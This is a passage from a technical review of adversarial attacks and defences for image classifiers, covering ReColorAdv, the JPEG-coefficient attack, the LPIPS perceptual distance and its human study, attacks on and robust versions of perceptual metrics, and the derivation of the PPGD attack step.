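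These combined attacks are harder to withstand than the sets of attacks in the PAT experiments, which never change an image's colours, move its pixels and add noise all at once. Laidlaw and colleagues run each attack on a separate copy of the image and count the images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack, which they call union accuracy.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper doubted that ReColorAdv adds much, because it is weaker than the L∞ attack and because StAdv and L∞ together do nearly as well as all three attacks combined. The table largely supports this for the L∞-trained network, where adding ReColorAdv to the other two lowers accuracy only from 2.7% to 2.2%. For the TRADES-trained network, accuracy falls from 8.6% to 5.7%, a loss of a third of the images that were still classified correctly. Another reviewer thought that less visible changes could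 make up for ReColorAdv's lower strength. Laidlaw and Feizi offer some evidence for this, as adding ReColorAdv to an L∞ attack caused many more errors while the LPIPS distance from the original image rose little and sometimes fell.

Converting images to grey before classification raised an ordinary network's accuracy under ReColorAdv only from 3.0% to 4.1%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 88.3%. The attack can still change brightness, which is evidently enough to fool the network. Converting to grey should remove most of the effect of Aydin and colleagues' attack, which changes only the colour channels, but they found that it also lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about seven points.

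### ReColorAdv as a test for PAT

Laidlaw and colleagues use ReColorAdv bounds of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 in the PAT experiments on ImageNet-100. At these bounds, the attack succeeded 14.8%, 30.8% and 71.1% of the time against a network trained on ReColorAdv. The main comparison uses 0.06, at which people noticed ReColorAdv more often than any other attack in the study. For CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues say they kept the original bound, presumably 0.06 in CIELUV.

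Results from the two papers are not directly comparable, even at the same bound. A network trained on ReColorAdv kept 45.8% accuracy under the attack in the 2019 experiments and 65.0% in the PAT experiments, which used a ResNet-50 and 200 rounds of attack instead of 300. Training with twice the bound raised the PAT result to 81.2% at the original test bound, so matching the training bound to the test bound does not give the best accuracy that adversarial training can achieve.

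Training on ReColorAdv has little effect on accuracy on unaltered images and gives almost no protection against other attacks. On ImageNet-100, the ReColorAdv-trained network classified 90.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was 69.3% under ReColorAdv but at most 0.2% under L∞, L2, StAdv and JPEG attacks. The L∞-trained network had 37.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv, although it was not trained on that attack. A high ReColorAdv score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the same imbalance. Its ReColorAdv-trained network had 79.1% accuracy under ReColorAdv but 0.03% under L∞ attacks and 0.4% under StAdv, while its L2-trained network had 33.9% under ReColorAdv.

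## The JPEG attack: changes made in compressed form

The JPEG attack changes the numbers stored in a JPEG file rather than the pixels themselves. Each number sets the strength of one wave pattern in a small square of the picture, so changing them adds or removes ripples and fine texture. The attack first appeared in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019).

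### How JPEG encodes an image

*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) describes JPEG encoding as a chain of operations that a neural-network library can run. The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. To save space, the encoder then averages Cb and Cr over squares of 2 × 2 pixels. A 224 × 224 picture keeps its 50,176 brightness values but only 12,544 values in each colour channel, for a total of 75,264, half as many as an Lp attacker controls.

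The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block $B$:

$$C(u,v) = \tfrac14\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} B(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}.$$

Here $\alpha(0) = 1/\sqrt2$, and α is 1 for every other frequency. The transform turns the block's 64 values into 64 coefficients $C(u,v)$. $C(0,0)$ is eight times the block's average, and larger $u$ and $v$ correspond to higher frequencies in the two directions. The inverse transform recovers the block exactly.

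Quantisation, the next step, does lose information. The encoder divides each coefficient by its entry in a fixed table $Q$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. At quality 50, the brightness table has 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. A lowest-frequency coefficient of 37 becomes 37/16 ≈ 2.3, which rounds to 2, and the decoder turns it back into 32. A highest-frequency coefficient of 37 becomes 37/99 ≈ 0.37, which rounds to 0 and is lost. Every entry doubles at quality 25 and halves at quality 75.

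### Changing the coefficients

Kang and colleagues limit the largest difference between the encoded versions of the two images:

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x) - \mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The attacker encodes the image as JPEG coefficients and runs PGD on them under an L∞ bound, as one would with pixels. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the classifier to the pixels, then through the decoder to the coefficients. The attacker then decodes the result into an ordinary image and feeds it to the classifier.

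Kang and colleagues decode the changed coefficients with an inverse of the transform, and their definition of the attack includes no rounding. Rounding before decoding would change what the attacker can achieve. Suppose ε is 0.125 and a coefficient is 3.40 after division by the table. The attacker can raise it to 3.525, which would round to 4 instead of 3, so a small permitted change would become a whole step. A coefficient of 3.10 can reach only 3.225, which would still round to 3.

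Rounding is also a problem for gradient methods because its slope is zero almost everywhere. To attack classifiers that compress their inputs, Shin and Song replace it with

$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3,$$

where $\lfloor x \rceil$ is the nearest whole number. For 3.40 this gives 3.064, with a slope of 0.48, so the attacker can tell which way to push. For 3.10 the slope is only 0.03, and at a whole number it is zero. The largest error, at values halfway between whole numbers, is 0.125. The function also still jumps there, from 3.125 to 3.875 as $x$ passes 3.5, and the gradient doesn't include the jump.

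*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) compares the cubic approximation of rounding with one based on Fourier series. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for protecting photographs against deepfake generation, rounds exactly on the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass. In *Differentiable JPEG* (2024), Reich and colleagues report a version whose output matches a real encoder's more closely than the best earlier version did. The average improvement is 3.47 decibels, which corresponds to less than half the squared error.

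Matching real JPEG encoding exactly matters most when a real encoder will process the image before it reaches the classifier. In the JPEG attack, the classifier receives the decoded pixels directly. If an implementation included approximate rounding, errors in the rounding would change which images the attacker can produce, but any image that fools the classifier would still count as a successful attack.

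### From coefficients to pixels

The DCT is orthonormal, so it preserves straight-line distances. If both frequencies of a coefficient are above zero, changing the coefficient by 16 changes each value in the block by at most 16/4 = 4 levels. For $u = v = 1$, two opposite corners of the block brighten by about 3.8 levels, the other two darken by the same amount, and the centre hardly changes.

Changes to many coefficients add up. If all 64 coefficients of a brightness block change by 16, the total L2 change is 16 × √64 = 128, and the root-mean-square change per pixel is 16 levels. The attacker can choose the signs so that all the waves reinforce each other at one pixel. That pixel then changes by about 112 levels, while the root-mean-square change of the others is about 8. A limit on each coefficient therefore allows much larger changes to single pixels than an L∞ bound of the same size.

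### What one unit of ε means

On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues test JPEG bounds of 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25 for images with pixel values from 0 to 255. The attack's definition does not give their unit, but the results rule out the simplest reading, that the bound ε applies to the raw DCT coefficients.

Under that reading, a bound of 0.125 would let any pixel's brightness change by at most 0.9 levels, even if every coefficient changed by the full bound. With the two colour channels included, no red, green or blue value could change by more than about 2.4 levels. The attack would then stay within an L∞ bound of 4 levels, apart from the colour detail that the encoding discards. But Laidlaw and colleagues' L∞-trained network had 55.7% accuracy against L∞ changes of 4 levels and only 10.8% against the JPEG attack at 0.125.

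One unit is more plausibly one quantisation step, so ε would apply after division by the table. It must apply before any rounding, because two different whole numbers can't be 0.125 apart. At quality 50, a bound of 0.125 would let the lowest-frequency brightness coefficient move by 2 and the highest by about 12. If every brightness coefficient in a block moved to its limit, the root-mean-square change would be about 8 levels per pixel. A higher quality setting has smaller steps, so the same ε would allow less change. The definition doesn't fix the quality, so bounds from different implementations may not match.

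At the three bounds, the attack succeeded 19.5%, 25.2% and 44.0% of the time against a network trained on it. People called 6%, 16% and 51% of the image pairs different. The PAT experiments used the three smallest of the six bounds that Kang and colleagues recommend for ImageNet-100, which go up to 2. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the best adversarially trained network kept 83.2% accuracy at 0.125, 34.8% at 1 and 1.1% at 2. Their attacks had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. People already noticed about half of the changes at 0.25, so much larger bounds would test visible changes.

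### L1 and L2 variants, and CIFAR-10

Kang and colleagues also provide versions that limit the L1 or L2 norm of the coefficient changes. The L1 version limits the total size of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate much of that total in a few coefficients. The recommended L1 bounds for ImageNet-100 range from 256 to 131,072. Each bound applies to the total over 75,264 coefficients, so a bound of 4,096 allows an average change of about 0.05 per coefficient.

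Projecting onto an L1 ball is harder than clipping, so Kang and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. In each round, it finds the point in the permitted set that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way there. The result is a weighted average of two permitted points, so it stays within the bound. The L1 attack's changes look small against an undefended network, which is easy to fool, but they can distort images heavily against a defended one.

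Laidlaw and colleagues used only the L∞ version of the JPEG attack and left the attack out of their CIFAR-10 tests. Union accuracy therefore covers four attacks on CIFAR-10 (L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv), and those four plus JPEG on ImageNet-100. They don't explain the omission, but image size may be the reason. A CIFAR-10 image has only 16 brightness blocks and four blocks in each colour channel, and Kang and colleagues wrote in their first paper that they believed the attack needed full-resolution images. They later ran it on CIFAR-10, where the best trained network kept 83.1% accuracy at a bound of 0.125. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) also tests CIFAR-10 networks against both the L∞ and L1 versions.

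### Compression as a defence and as a corruption

Researchers proposed compression as a defence before the JPEG attack existed. The defender compresses and decompresses every incoming image, hoping that quantisation will remove the attacker's changes and keep the features a classifier needs. Shin and Song tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, using an iterative attack that could change each pixel by one level. The attack reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 1.6% without compression. With compression at quality 25, accuracy was 60.2% on unaltered images and 52.0% on attacked ones, so the defence seemed to work.

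The attacker in that test had ignored the compression. When Shin and Song included their differentiable JPEG in the gradient calculation, accuracy at quality 25 fell to 12.9%. These images were less effective against the same network without compression, which classified 62.2% of them correctly. An attack that combined gradients from several quality settings and from the network without compression worked more widely, reducing accuracy to 9.1% without compression and 27.9% at quality 25.

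Shin and Song's attacker changes pixels within an L∞ bound, and the defender compresses the image. Kang and colleagues' attack applies the bound to the compressed form and doesn't require the defender to compress anything, so a network that resists one attack can still fail against the other.

JPEG compression also appears in ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. There the compression has a fixed severity and doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas the JPEG attack searches for the coefficients that do most harm. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training generally helped against such corruptions too, but an attack and a corruption of the same type could affect networks in opposite ways.

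### Training on the JPEG attack alone

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one ImageNet-100 network only on the JPEG attack. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of their networks trained on L∞ and L2 changes, all at the middle bounds.

| Training | No attack | JPEG | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
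| JPEG | 84.8 | 74.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 10.8 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 56.6 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |

The network trained against the JPEG attack kept 74.8% accuracy under that attack, but only 1.8% under L2 changes and 0.3% under StAdv. The L2-trained network transferred much better, keeping 56.6% under the JPEG attack.

The quantisation table may explain part of this imbalance. If ε counts quantisation steps, the JPEG attack can change high frequencies a lot but low frequencies very little. JPEG training would then include almost no large low-frequency changes, and an L2 attack can put its whole budget into those. L2 training covers both low and high frequencies. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this explanation.

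In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, Sielmann trained a network on several JPEG attacks at once, each concentrated on a different part of the frequency range. The network withstood changes across the whole range as well as attacks on pixel values. The poor transfer to L2 may therefore come from how the standard attack divides its budget among the frequencies, and dividing it differently could improve the transfer. A different division is less likely to help against StAdv, whose displacements can change low and high frequencies together by far more than these bounds allow.

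## The LPIPS distance and how well it matches human judgement

Each attack described so far has a bound in its own unit, such as brightness levels, displacement or JPEG coefficients, but PAT needs one distance that covers all of them. It uses Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They found that comparing two images by a neural network's activations matched people's judgements of similarity much better than earlier measures did. This held for several kinds of network, including networks trained without labels.

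### From activations to a distance

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a grid of positions, with one number, called an activation, per channel at each position. A large activation means that a particular pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at that place in the image. Laidlaw and colleagues compute the LPIPS distance in four steps.

1. *Choose the layers.* In AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, they take the activations after each of the first five ReLU functions, which replace negative values with zero. In ResNet-50 they take the outputs of its four main groups of layers.
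2. *Normalise over channels.* At each position, they divide the activations by their joint L2 norm. In a layer with two channels, activations of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. If the altered image has 6 and 8 there, these also become 0.6 and 0.8, so the position adds nothing to the distance. If it has 4 and 3, they become 0.8 and 0.6, and the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.
3. *Scale by layer size.* They divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions. For a 224-pixel-wide image, AlexNet's first layer has 55 × 55 positions and its fifth has 13 × 13. Without this step, the first layer would count about 18 times as much as the fifth.
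4. *Measure the distance.* They join the values from all layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$ and take the straight-line distance between the vectors of the two images.

If $\hat g_l(x)$ stands for the normalised activations of layer $l$, whose grid is $w_l$ wide and $h_l$ high, the whole calculation is

$$\phi(x) = \Big(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ldots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\Big), \qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

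Because the activations are never negative, the squared difference at one position is at most 2, and the AlexNet distance can't exceed √(5 × 2), or about 3.2. If the activations at every position in all five layers changed from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the distance would be √(5 × 0.08), or about 0.63. The PAT experiments mostly test classifiers at an AlexNet bound of 0.5.

The original LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements, and it leaves out the final square root. Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights because the unweighted distance also matches human judgement well and doesn't need to be fitted to human judgements. A distance of 0.5 in their version would be 0.25 without the square root, and the weights would change it further. LPIPS values from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

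### The neural perceptual threat model

For an image $x$ and a bound ε, the neural perceptual threat model (NPTM) contains every image $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$. The distance at which a change becomes visible may differ between images, but the PAT experiments use the same ε for all of them.

Which images fall within the NPTM depends on the network used to compute the distance. A self-bounded attack uses the classifier under attack, while an externally bounded attack uses a separate, fixed network. The same ε is not equivalent in the two cases, because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore pair a self-bounded ε of 0.25 with an external one of 0.5 when they compare the two kinds of attack on ImageNet-100.

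A self-bounded distance also changes whenever the classifier's weights change, so the set of permitted images shifts from step to step during training. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet for their main tests because, with self-bounded distances, each finished classifier they compared would face a different set of images at the same ε. With an external network, however, the attacker can look for changes that affect the classifier strongly and AlexNet only weakly.

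### Agreement with people on ordinary distortions

To collect human judgements, Zhang and colleagues showed participants a reference image and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the reference. The distortions included blur, compression and the output of programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge images. A metric's choice is the version with the smaller distance to the reference.

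*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports scores on this test of 69.8% for LPIPS with AlexNet, 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM, an established index of image quality. People score only 73.9% on average because they often disagree with each other, so LPIPS closes about three-fifths of the gap between L2 and a typical person. In the 12,227 cases where all participants made the same choice, LPIPS agreed with them 92.4% of the time, compared with 79.7% for L2 and 80.8% for SSIM.

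This is good evidence about single images, but it doesn't test what PAT needs from the metric. A metric can rank two visible distortions correctly without identifying the point at which a distortion becomes visible, and none of these distortions were chosen to fool a classifier.

### The 2021 human study

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore ran a study on adversarial images, published with the 2021 conference version of their paper. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an altered version of it, in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. Participants then said whether the two images were the same or different. The altered images came from seven attacks at three bounds each, and every attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it.

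The study collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs. That makes about 670 answers for each combination of attack and bound, although the paper reports about 1,000. Some pairs were identical, and participants called 4.1% of these different, so a figure of 6% or 7% is only slightly above this false-alarm rate. The table shows how often participants called the other pairs different.

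| Attack | Bounds | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (levels) | 2, 4, 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (levels) | 600, 1200, 2400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

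At the medium bounds, people missed most of the changes from every attack. At the large bounds they noticed many, including 39% of the L∞ changes bounded at 8 levels, the bound researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10. The study covered only ImageNet-100, so it doesn't show how visible the same changes are in images of 32 × 32 pixels. People also saw the images only briefly, and would probably notice more if they could compare two images for longer.

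At the medium bounds, participants noticed ReColorAdv in 42% of pairs, compared with 9% to 17% for L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and PPGD. ReColorAdv is therefore an exception to Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that bounds with the same label are similarly perceptible. Its small bound (14%) is a closer match to the medium bounds of those five attacks. A classifier's accuracy under the medium ReColorAdv attack thus partly measures its resistance to visible colour changes.

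*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing how visible attacks are to people, adds some evidence that colour changes are easy to notice. Among its six attacks, the three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, were generally harder to notice than the colour-based ones. SemAdv, the simplest attack, was harder to notice than four of the other five, contrary to the expected pattern that newer and more complex attacks are less visible.

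ReColorAdv's high visibility is a problem with the choice of its bound, which is in units of colour, whereas the difference between PPGD and LPA concerns LPIPS itself. Both attacks have the same AlexNet bound but search differently. PPGD projects its images back inside the bound, while LPA mainly penalises leaving it. At a bound of 0.5, participants noticed LPA 27% of the time and PPGD 9% of the time. This gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even if the five answers on each pair always agreed and each combination therefore had only about 133 independent answers.

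PPGD's images may lie further inside the bound. Or changes at the same LPIPS distance may be more visible in some images than in others, and LPA, the stronger attack, may find more of the visible ones. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, an LPIPS bound of 0.5 doesn't determine how often people will notice the changes.

### What the correlation of 0.94 leaves open

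To compare LPIPS with people's answers, Laidlaw and colleagues correlated the average LPIPS distance of each attack's image pairs with the share of those pairs that participants called different. LPIPS with AlexNet had the highest correlation, 0.94. L2, SSIM and LPIPS with other networks all had lower correlations, though an ordinary ResNet-50 came close. Even LPIPS with a randomly weighted network had a higher correlation than L2. This matters for self-bounded PAT because its distance comes from an almost untrained classifier in the first few epochs.

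Each attack's bound doubles from small to medium and again from medium to large, and participants noticed the larger changes more often for all seven attacks. Any measure that grows with the size of a change would therefore show some of the correlation. Ranking different kinds of change correctly is harder, and the study has only seven attacks with which to test whether LPIPS does this.

Averages can also hide errors on single images. Suppose an attack produces 100 pairs with an average LPIPS distance of 0.5, and people notice the change in 20 of them. Those 20 might have the largest distances, in which case a slightly lower bound would remove them and keep the rest. Or they might be spread across all distances, so that no bound could separate visible changes from invisible ones. The attack's average distance and visibility would be the same in both cases, so the correlation can't distinguish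 them.

A threat model applies its bound to each image separately, and an attacker looks for the most harmful image within that bound. PAT therefore needs LPIPS to be accurate for individual images, which is a stronger requirement than the study tests. Laidlaw and colleagues released the images and answers, so other researchers could test this requirement, but five answers per pair would give only a rough estimate of how visible the difference between the two images is.

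### How LPIPS can be fooled

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so attackers can fool it in the same way as a classifier. In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) made images that look alike score as far apart, and images that look different score as close. They attacked the original weighted version of LPIPS, using VGG and SqueezeNet as the underlying networks.

The first attack searches for images that differ greatly from a photograph but have a small LPIPS distance from it. The bound is the LPIPS distance between the photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it. Within that bound, the attack searches for the image closest, pixel by pixel, to a completely different photograph. With VGG, the resulting images were on average 16 times as far from the original in L2 distance as the noisy copy was, and the published examples look nothing like slightly noisy photographs.

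The second attack kept the L2 change small and made the LPIPS distance as large as possible. With VGG, the distance rose to 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the set, although the altered image still looked much like the original.

Kettunen and colleagues attribute both results to LPIPS being more sensitive to small changes in some directions than in others. Near an image $x_0$, the weighted, squared distance to $x_0 + v$ is approximately $\tfrac12 v^\top H v$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvalues of $H$ measure how fast the distance grows in different directions. For LPIPS, the largest eigenvalue was about 112 million times the smallest. Since this distance grows with the square of the length of $v$, an attacker can move about √112,000,000, or 10,600, times as far in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one for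 the same LPIPS distance. This estimate holds only for small changes, but it shows how an LPIPS ball can be far longer in some directions than in others.

Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS with its learned weights. PAT uses the AlexNet version as its external distance, but without those weights. They used cases from the two-alternative test where all participants agreed, and altered the image people had judged closer to the reference to try to make LPIPS rank it as further away. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most about 3.8 levels. FGSM, a single-step attack, could change it by up to about 6.4 levels, and the one-pixel attack changed one pixel without using gradients. The table shows how often each attack reversed a correct ranking.

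| Metric | PGD | FGSM | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 64% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 27% | 67% |

DISTS is another learned metric, designed to tolerate small changes in texture and geometry. It resisted PGD and FGSM about as well as L2 did, so learned metrics needn't be as fragile as LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes imperceptible from their own inspection, without asking participants. This is plausible for PGD, since people noticed only 11% of the L∞ changes of 4 levels in the 2021 study, although Ghildyal and Liu's patches were only 64 pixels wide.

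StAdv also works against LPIPS. It reversed 41% of the rankings that the AlexNet version had right, and some of the resulting images also fooled metrics that the attack had not used. Adding ten PGD steps to StAdv made the images transfer better, raising the share of the VGG version's correct rankings that they reversed from 6% to 28%.

The two kinds of error affect PAT differently. If visibly different images have a small LPIPS distance, they fall inside the NPTM. PAT then trains on some changes that people can see, which may reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and an LPA attack may count as successful even if its image lies outside the perceptual threat model. If images that look the same have a large LPIPS distance, they fall outside the NPTM. PAT doesn't train on these, so any robustness to them has to come from training on other changes, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within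 the LPIPS bound and can still use them.

### Robust metrics

Kettunen and colleagues propose an alternative, E-LPIPS, which applies the same random transformation to both images, measures the LPIPS distance between them, and averages this distance over many transformations. The transformations include shifts, flips, changes of brightness and reductions in size. An attacker then has to find one change that fools the metric under all of them. E-LPIPS also compares more layers and randomly switches off 1% of the activations. Together these changes cut the distance produced by the first attack from 16 times the noisy copy's distance to 3 times, while agreement with human judgement stayed about the same, at 69.2%.

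A single random evaluation of E-LPIPS takes only about 10% longer than ordinary LPIPS, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 for a precise distance. Checking a strict bound at every training step would therefore take a lot of computation. E-LPIPS is also vulnerable to StAdv. Ghildyal and Liu's StAdv images reversed 21% of its correct rankings, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG.

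Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained the metric itself in *R-LPIPS*. They kept AlexNet fixed and retrained only the LPIPS weights, on image pairs in which PGD had altered one image. On one group of distortions, those produced by neural networks, L∞ changes of 8 levels to one image lowered agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for ordinary LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS. The gain is moderate, perhaps because the retrained weights can only rescale what the unprotected AlexNet produces.

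*R-LPIPS* also showed that L∞ changes of up to 0.05 could push nearly every ImageNet-100 image beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5, which it treats as the point where people can see a difference. The example is weaker than it seems because people may notice many of these changes. A change of 0.05 is almost 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, and participants in the 2021 study noticed 39% of changes of only 8 levels. They noticed PPGD in 9% of pairs at an LPIPS bound of 0.5 and in only 25% at a bound of 1, so that study didn't find a threshold at 0.5. The 0.5 in *R-LPIPS* is also not the same distance as in the PAT experiments, because its printed formula has weights and no square root.

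The most serious claim in the R-LPIPS paper is that PAT fails once R-LPIPS replaces LPIPS in the attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.5 in both cases, the accuracy of PAT-AlexNet fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The accuracy of PAT-self fell from 13.1% to 3.1% under PPGD and from 2.1% to zero under LPA.

But the two bounds may not be equally strict, even though their numbers are equal. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that L∞ changes of almost 13 levels on ImageNet-100 stayed far below an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5, even when the changes were optimised to increase that distance. If this also holds on CIFAR-10, the new attacks could make larger changes than the L∞ attack of 8 levels, under which PAT-AlexNet kept only 28.7% accuracy. The lower accuracies may therefore come largely from a looser bound. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe their example images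 as looking unchanged, but they didn't run a human study to match the two bounds by how visible the changes are.

### Certified metrics

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a metric with a proven limit on how much small pixel changes can alter its output. They first attacked DreamSim, a newer metric that combines features from three large networks and agrees with people in 96.2% of cases on its own two-alternative test. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changes to the reference image with an L2 norm of 0.5 lowered the agreement to 46.3%, worse than guessing, and changes with a norm of 2 lowered it to 0.9%.

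LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one network $f$ that is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2.$$

The network was trained first to imitate DreamSim's features and then on human judgements. Its outputs have length 1, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the inner product of their outputs. Changing one image by δ can therefore change its distance to another image by at most $\|\delta\|_2$.

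The same property protects rankings. Suppose a reference $x$ is closer to $x_1$ than to $x_0$, by a margin $M = d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1)$. This margin equals the inner product of $f(x)$ with $f(x_1) - f(x_0)$, so a change of δ to the reference can reduce it by at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2$. The ranking is safe against every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{M}{\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2}.$$

If the two distances are 0.36 and 0.30, and the outputs for $x_0$ and $x_1$ are 0.2 apart, then $R = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3$. No attack can reverse this ranking with an L2 change of less than 0.3.

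LipSim agreed with people in 85.6% of cases without an attack and in 72.2% under attacks with L2 changes of 2. Its guarantees cover much smaller changes. A version trained for larger margins agreed with people in 82.9% of cases, and its certified score was 66.4% for L2 changes up to 36/255, 44.9% up to 72/255 and 23.5% up to 108/255. The largest of these limits is about 0.42, while the medium L2 attack in the PAT experiments allows 4.7, about eleven times as much.

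In a threat model, the limit on LipSim's distance would keep more of the invisible L2 changes inside the bound, because it prevents a small pixel change from producing a large distance. But two visibly different images could still have a small distance. Even a metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the limit. The proof also doesn't cover small shifts of a whole image, because their L2 distance is often large.

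More recent papers propose other robust metrics. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds them from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text, and claims the best robustness so far. *BiRQA* (2026) proposes another robust measure of image quality. A better metric could replace LPIPS in PAT without changing the form of the training problem. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest doing this with R-LPIPS.

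Attack researchers have also become less willing to rely on LPIPS alone. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality, including LPIPS and DISTS, because single measures can disagree on adversarial images and can themselves be attacked. Nine scores can describe a finished image better than one, but PAT would have to combine them into a single distance to use them as a bound during training.

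## PPGD and LPA: attacks bounded by LPIPS

Training or testing a classifier against the neural perceptual threat model requires a way to find the harmful images inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks for this. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) is a version of PGD whose steps and projections use LPIPS. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) lets the image leave the bound during the search, at the price of a penalty. Both attempt the same problem:

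$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x), y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\tilde x$ is the altered one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin loss and $\phi$ is the vector of normalised activations that LPIPS compares. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the loss at 1 in their 2020 preprint, so it stops increasing once the wrong logit exceeds the true one by 1.

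PGD's step and projection are both hard to adapt to an LPIPS bound. Under LPIPS, each pixel affects many activations, and the effect depends on the picture and on the changes already made to other pixels. The set of permitted images may not be convex, so the average of two permitted images may lie outside the bound. No simple formula gives the nearest permitted image.

### The PPGD step

PPGD simplifies the problem by treating both networks as linear near the current image. A small change $\delta$ then shifts the activations by $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how fast each activation responds to each pixel value. The same change raises the loss by $(\nabla\hat f)^\top\delta$, where $\nabla\hat f$ is the gradient of the loss. For a step of size η, measured in LPIPS, the attacker solves

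$$\max_\delta\; (\nabla\hat f)^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta.$$

At the best step, no small trade between pixels can raise the loss without using more of the LPIPS allowance. The gradient of the loss must therefore point the same way as the gradient of $\|J\delta\|_2^2$, which is $2J^\top J\delta$. This gives $J^\top J\delta = c\,\nabla\hat f$ for some positive number $c$. Solving for δ and choosing $c$ so that the step uses the whole allowance gives

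$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\hat f}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\hat f\|_2}.$$

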